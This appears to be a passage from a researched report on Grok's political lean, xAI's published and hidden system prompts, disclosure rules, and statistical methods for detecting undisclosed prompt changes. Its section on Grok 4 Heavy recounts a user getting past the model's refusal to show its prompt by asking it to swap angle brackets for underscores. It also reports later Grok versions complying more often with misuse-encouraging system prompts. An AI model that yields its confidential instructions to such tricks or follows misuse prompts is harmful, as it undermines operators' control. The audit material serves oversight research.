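The extra text might be ordinary. The instructions a model needs to use a search tool can alone run to hundreds of tokens, and a safety prefix like the one xAI described for Grok 4 Fast would add more, if Grok 4.7 has one. The token count is also consistent with a line on political objectivity, like the one in Microsoft's description, or a line that favours certain sources.

A simple first check would be to compare the token count with search on and off. If most of the extra tokens disappear when search is off, they are probably instructions for the search tool. If they remain, they can't produce Republican picks by themselves, because Grok made hardly any picks without search. They could still influence what Grok searches for, as general advice about sources may have done when Grok 4 looked up Musk's views.

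### Which differences can the tests isolate?

The tests differ in almost every respect at once.

| Test | Version | System prompt | Search | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI's safeguards | Not reported | Mirrored factual comparisons | Average bias 0.36, direction unknown |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI's own | Not reported | Mirrored requests for help | 96% even-handed |
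| Schaul, June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | The newspaper's, on style only | Not reported | Policy questions in 30 words | More left than right |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Grok 4.7 | None by the testers, 1,240 unseen tokens | On | Name a candidate | 92% Republican among two-party picks |
| Convovo's follow-up | Grok 4.7 | None by the testers | Off | Choose between named candidates | Refused throughout in 441 of 479 races |

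None of the tests isolates the effect of the model version. xAI might have moved Grok to the right between versions 4.3 and 4.7, which would produce results much like these. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists both versions, so a tester could put the newspaper's questions to Grok 4.7 and Convovo's to Grok 4.3. Until someone does, the change from left-leaning arguments in June to Republican picks in October isn't evidence of retraining.

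Because Convovo demanded one name, Grok would choose the Republican every time even if it favoured the Republican only slightly in each race. The 92% figure therefore measures how consistent the preference is, not how strong. Convovo didn't test a less forceful question in the same set-up. Grok's policy answers in June and its candidate picks in October may also measure different things, since someone can support higher taxes on the wealthy and still prefer a particular Republican.

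The original Dartmouth and Stanford study used the same style prompt with longer answers, but it tested older models, so a comparison couldn't separate the effect of answer length from that of model version. Having Grok 4.3 answer the same questions in 30 words and in 300 would show whether length affects its political lean.

Convovo came closest to isolating the effect of search. One of its versions kept the original question and removed only search, but Grok's 441 refusals come from the version that added names. GPT is a partial control for that version. It got the same names and parties and kept its lean, so adding them doesn't by itself make a model stop choosing. The most plausible reading is that search caused most of the difference in Grok's behaviour, though which of the three steps matters most is unknown. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen*, a German report on the study, attributes the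 models' tilt to their choice of sources and topics, which fits Grok better than it fits GPT.

Together, the results suggest that Grok's weights lean somewhat left on policy, with exceptions such as trans rights, and don't readily produce an endorsement. But when Grok can use search and is told to pick someone, it heavily favours Republicans.

### Biographies in Grokipedia

The results differ again for long-form writing. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. The study used a language model to estimate whether each sentence's author seemed to support conservatives or liberals.

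Nearly nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia. Democratic ones hardly moved on average, which looks like a tilt towards one party until the researchers sort the politicians by their voting records in Congress. On a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia follows roughly

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

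Politicians who score below about −0.3 get biographies that read as more liberal than Wikipedia's, and those who score higher get more conservative ones. The biographies therefore shift slightly to the right overall, but the larger effect is to move the two ends of the scale further apart.

Musk's political interests don't seem to have increased the shift. It was 0.172 for Republicans in races where Musk's campaign group had spent at least $100,000 and 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races without its money, a difference well within what chance could produce.

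Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would resemble the voting test, where Grok's choice seems to have depended on the material in its context. But their method can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing that politician's positions at greater length. Grokipedia also doesn't show how Grok writes without a prompt, because xAI presumably gives the model instructions for writing articles.

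### Has xAI trained Grok to be more conservative?

Musk wanted to change Grok's answers through training as well as prompts, but xAI doesn't describe any political retraining in its technical documents. In the Grok 4 model card, xAI says it trained the model on public internet data, data from users, contractors and third parties, and internally generated data, then used supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning. xAI mentions "truth-seeking" as an aim and checks whether training has caused political bias, but the remedy it describes is the system prompt.

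According to its later model cards, xAI relies more on training for safety in general. It used example answers to teach Grok 4.1 to refuse harmful requests, and put filters in front of the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the company also used a language model to spot undesirable behaviour during training and reduced the reward for that behaviour. The same approach could change a model's politics, but the card describes using it only against harms such as deception, sabotage and sycophancy.

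That card reports no political score, so readers can't use it to tell whether Grok 4.20 improved on Grok 4's 0.36. xAI's earlier *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also left out the test, which makes more sense for a model that mostly writes software than for a general chatbot that Musk was promoting on its politics. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a section on "epistemic bias", which may overlap with the omitted test.

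Musk's promotion of Grok 4.20 was much less restrained than the card. In a post quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming and technology site, he wrote "Grok 4.20 is BASED" and praised the model for not equivocating when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered "No", while ChatGPT and Claude ended up answering "yes". A screenshot of one answer can't show whether training or a prompt produced it. If xAI did train its 2026 models to be conservative on every issue, the effect was limited, because Grok 4.3 still leaned left on the Washington Post's questions.

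Training did change how closely the model follows its instructions. In xAI's tests of system prompts that encourage misuse, Grok 4 cooperated 16% of the time, Grok 4.1 20% and Grok 4.20 32%. The company calls the latest increase a side effect of better instruction-following. The tests weren't about politics, but if the same tendency applies to political instructions, a few unseen lines in an API system prompt would shift a newer Grok's political answers more than Grok 4's.

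## Do published prompts show outsiders what steers Grok?

xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's system prompts, but Convovo's researchers couldn't read the extra text in their requests to Grok 4.7. xAI published prompts for about six months, with gaps, and last updated the files in November 2025. The files helped outsiders explain one political shift within two days, but they never included everything that xAI's software sent to the model.

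### What xAI put on GitHub

xAI keeps the prompts in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every edit, on GitHub. The company opened it within days of the South Africa replies. According to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies The Verge checked that had made their system prompts public. Outsiders sometimes had to trick other chatbots into repeating their instructions, as people did with Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

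SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary on a site that tracks software projects, lists prompts for the Grok 3 chat assistant, the @grok bot, the button that explains a post, and DeepSearch, a search feature. By November 2025, xAI had added the Grok 4 chat prompt and the prefixes that its API puts before customers' requests, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. Convovo couldn't see this kind of text, and it tested a later model, so the published prefixes may not match what its requests contained.

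The published prompts are templates written in a format called Jinja. They contain ordinary English, slots that xAI's software fills with text, and conditions that determine when the software includes a passage. A reader therefore sees the fixed wording but not always the text the model received in a particular conversation.

Each commit shows which lines xAI deleted and added, and readers can also open a whole file as it stood on an earlier date. The commit's recorded time is when someone changed the public copy, which could be before or after xAI changed the live product.

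### How outsiders used the edit of 6 July

The change history was most useful after xAI added the lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims, because it let *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* quote the new lines and give the time of the edit to the minute.

Quiroz-Gutierrez was able to compare the same edit with May's wording to explain users' complaints that Grok had moved right. Fortune published this explanation on the morning of Tuesday 8 July, more than seven hours before xAI disabled the bot. The article dates the edit to Monday, but anyone can see from the change history that it was made on Sunday.

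Because xAI had left earlier prompts online, The New York Times could also ask Grok the same questions under successive versions, in an experiment that The Decoder summarises. Otherwise the reporters would have needed copies that users had happened to extract at the right time.

But the same edit led people towards an explanation that was incomplete at best. After Grok praised Hitler, Michigan Public and PolitiFact both cited the new lines to explain its behaviour, and Willison first guessed the same. The restored instructions weren't public, so people looked for the cause in what was, and the published line was plausible enough that they had little reason to suspect anything else.

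### Text that never reached the repository

After this omission, Willison wrote in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI's manual updating was "clearly not adequate" and urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Employees who copy files by hand can forget one, publish it late or publish a version that isn't live.

Automatic updates would fix the delay, but they might not have included the July instructions. xAI traced those to code "upstream" of the bot, so a tool that copied only the prompt files could have missed text added by another program. To show that text, xAI would have to publish the full prompt after all its software had assembled it. In its statement on the incident, reproduced in *Groks instructies*, the company promised only to add the bot's new prompt to the repository.

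The omission of the system prompt for Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, seemed more deliberate. When an anonymous subscriber asked for the prompt, the model replied after 98 seconds that it was unable to show it. Asked whether its instructions forbade this, it answered "Yes". Sometimes it began to print the prompt and then stopped. This appeared to reverse Babuschkin's February policy of letting users see what xAI asked of Grok.

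Willison later added two notes that weaken this reading. The prompt apparently contains tags in angle brackets, which the website may have failed to display, so the refusal could have been an interface fault. Another user got a long passage out of Heavy by asking it to replace the brackets with underscores, but Heavy might have found that passage by searching the web for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, and Willison concluded that outsiders couldn't tell. Heavy's "Yes" doesn't settle it either, because Grok's accounts of its own instructions had been unreliable in May.

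xAI also wrote prompts for personas, the characters that users can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported in August 2025 that Grok's own website was exposing them. They covered a romantic anime character, a therapist, a doctor and a "crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on 4chan. The Future of Life Institute's list of the repository's contents from that November doesn't include any persona prompts.

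The conspiracist persona makes it harder to judge Grok's politics from screenshots. If Grok tells a user that a secret cabal runs the world, it may be following a persona prompt that xAI wrote for that purpose, and the main chat prompt would not show this.

### No updates since November 2025

As of September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the prompt repository's last update as 18 November 2025. The company was still using GitHub, and updated the code for X's feed and for its own coding agent on 10 September 2026. The prompt updates had already become less frequent in autumn 2025. In late October, the page showed no changes to the prompts since 2 September.

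The repository's final update came a day after the date on xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, so it may have covered that model, but the newest chat model on the Future of Life Institute's list is Grok 4. Either way, the repository doesn't cover the models xAI released in 2026, including Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7, which outsiders tested for political lean.

For newer models, people again depend on extracted copies. One collection has a *Grok 4.2* page with a prompt that tells Grok to lead a team of agents named Harper, Benjamin and Lucas. If the copy is genuine, the final answer also depends on messages between agents that users may never see. The page's details need some caution, though, because it dates the model to 2025, while xAI released its test version of Grok 4.20 in 2026.

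xAI's repository is still online with the system prompts for its 2025 products, but xAI had not updated it for months when Willison wrote a 2026 post about changes to Claude's prompt. In that post, he called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. Taken literally, this overlooks xAI's repository, but the lack of updates supports his claim for current models.

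xAI still publishes some prompts elsewhere. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the main system prompt. Willison found that the code had arrived in a single commit, so readers couldn't see how the prompt had developed. A coding agent's instructions also say little about how the public bot handles politics.

### What other companies publish

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their own chat services. It found the same in November, when it compared eight companies. Both editions wrongly date xAI's first prompt incident to 2024, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

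| Company | Chat prompts, November 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published for the web and mobile apps | Still publishing in August 2026 |
| xAI | Published for the app, the bot and the API prefix | No updates from 18 November 2025 to September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not published | Coding agent's instructions available in 2026 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | Not published | No known change |

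Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete too, since they don't apply to the API and omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. Anthropic logs its changes on a web page, so to compare versions line by line, Willison had an AI agent split the page into separate files with invented commit dates. As long as xAI kept its repository current, readers could compare versions without this extra work, and the files covered more products than Anthropic's page.

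Some companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, had released their models' weights by July 2025. Anyone can run such a model with their own system prompt or none, so researchers can measure its default lean without hidden text, which Convovo couldn't do with Grok. The weights don't reveal the instructions in the company's own chat service.

xAI isn't the only company to add text to API requests. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, although he hadn't supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French. His prompt had therefore joined OpenAI's hidden text without replacing it. Such a test can show that hidden text exists, but not everything that is in it.

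### Do any rules require disclosure?

A US executive order on politically neutral AI directs the White House budget office to let vendors show transparency by disclosing their system prompts (Federal Register, 2025), but the federal rules don't require disclosure in every purchase. Under the order, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

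The budget office's director set out the details that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

- its policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report biased answers.

System prompts are on a second list, for agencies that decide they need more information. A footnote suggests that agencies may need it for public-facing models. The list also covers prompts that a reseller adds to another company's model, which would otherwise be easy to miss.

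The memo doesn't require an agency that obtains a prompt to publish it. The rules also cover only what agencies buy, so they don't apply to the @grok bot on X. They exempt national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. The Department of Energy (2026) has since told staff in its own purchasing guidance that agencies must enforce both principles.

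Under the neutrality rule, a company could arguably give its model a partisan instruction and still comply, as long as users can easily see the instruction. Vought doesn't explain whether a file on GitHub is visible enough, and most Grok users have probably never opened one.

In 2025, xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, agreeing to include the system prompt in a report on each covered model. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, so they may inform regulators but not journalists or researchers.

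### Why a complete prompt still isn't enough

Even if xAI published all of its instructions the moment they went live, a reader could still misjudge what Grok would say, because the answer also depends on the thread, the search results, the software and the model's weights. Grok 4's searches for Musk's views and the instruction to match a post's tone had both shown this in July.

Providers can also change answers without adding any text. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes software that adjusts the score a model gives each possible next token before the system picks one. To turn the model's probability P into a desired probability Q, the software adds

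log(Q / P)

to the token's score. Imagine that a model is about to describe a new regulation and has a 60% chance of starting with its benefits and a 40% chance of starting with its costs. The provider wants 30% and 70%. Adding log(0.3/0.6) to the first score halves its probability, and adding log(0.7/0.4) to the second multiplies its probability by 1.75. The system now starts with the costs 70% of the time, with the same weights and the same prompt.

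A second model could have learned the 30–70 split in training. The two systems would give the same answers at the same rates, so an outsider who saw only their answers couldn't tell them apart, no matter how many questions they asked. Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem. The problem also applies to hidden prompts and search.

Camargo's argument is theoretical, and he offers no evidence that any major provider secretly adjusts scores for political reasons. The Grok episodes can also be explained without such adjustments. But the argument limits what anyone can conclude from a change in Grok's answers alone.

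Camargo proposes that providers publish a fingerprint of each part of the live system, including the weights, the system prompt and the search setup. A fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the file changes, so outsiders could detect a change while the provider kept the file private. If xAI had published one for the bot's fully assembled instructions, outsiders could have seen it change on 7 July while the public prompt stayed the same. They would have known that something was missing from the repository, though not what it was or whether it was biased.

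### Finding a hidden change from the answers

Kröger and Barkett compared two versions of Grok 4's prompt using a method that can also reveal hidden changes without the provider's cooperation. An auditor collects answers while the system is behaving normally, asks the same questions again later, and compares the two sets of answers. Kröger and Barkett adapted the method from a statistical test that Levin and colleagues designed to detect whether someone was using a copied system prompt.

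The test has five steps:

1. Ask several general questions many times in each period.
2. Use a second model to turn every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Average the vectors from each period, which gives two averages, a and b, and compute their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
4. For each question, mix the answers from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups, and compute the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
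5. Count how often the random groups are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, flag a change.

If nothing has changed between the periods, randomly shuffling answers between them should produce gaps similar to the real one. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. Shuffling within each question prevents an answer about schools from being compared with an answer about courts.

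Kröger and Barkett tried the test on three kinds of hidden instruction. The first gave the model a religious worldview, the second gave it sympathy for a conspiracy theory that it was told not to mention, and the third was a rewritten version of xAI's published Grok 4 prompt.

| Hidden instruction | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious worldview | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
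| Religious worldview | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious worldview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian version of xAI's prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy results are the most impressive because the questions never mentioned the conspiracy theories. The researchers asked about subjects such as economic inequality and education, and the test still detected 185 of 186 changes. But it may have detected something other than the theories. For example, the hidden text often described the model as a member of a close-knit community, which could have changed its tone on any subject.

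For the Grok experiment, Kröger and Barkett added one line about traditional values and "Judeo-Christian ethics" to xAI's prompt and revised four other lines. For example, they told Grok to favour sources that support limited government and to check media claims against "biblical values". They then asked five broad questions, including whether schools should focus on national pride or past injustices.

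All 37 detections in that experiment came from the same edited prompt, so they show that the test catches this edit reliably, but not whether it would catch others. The "neutral" version already contained xAI's lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims, so the experiment doesn't measure their effect. The researchers couldn't test the May edit because xAI never released its wording.

A larger weakness is the test's sensitivity to trivial edits, such as typing errors. Kröger and Barkett's control pairs used identical prompts, so their false-alarm figures don't show how often a harmless edit would trigger the test. xAI's prompt includes details of subscription plans, and the test might mistake an update to those for a political intervention. The researchers suggest following up with a measure of political position, which would show the direction of a change but cost more to run.

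Frequent testing produces more false alarms. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who ran one independent test a day on an unchanged system would have about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). A stricter threshold would lower that chance, but the auditor would miss more small changes.

The live @grok bot is harder to audit than a model with a fixed prompt because its search results change with the news. A new model or search tool could also trigger the test. Because the method compares averages, it could miss rare failures. If one reply in 10,000 praises Hitler, a few hundred test answers will probably include none, although the test might still detect a general change in tone caused by the same instructions.

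The test would be more useful if xAI kept its public prompt repository current. If the test flagged a change on a day when xAI had edited the public file, an auditor could run the old and new prompts on the same model to see whether the edit caused it. A flagged change with no published edit would suggest an undisclosed cause, such as a hidden instruction, a new model or different search results. xAI has not updated the published prompts since November 2025, so outsiders can no longer tell these cases apart for Grok.
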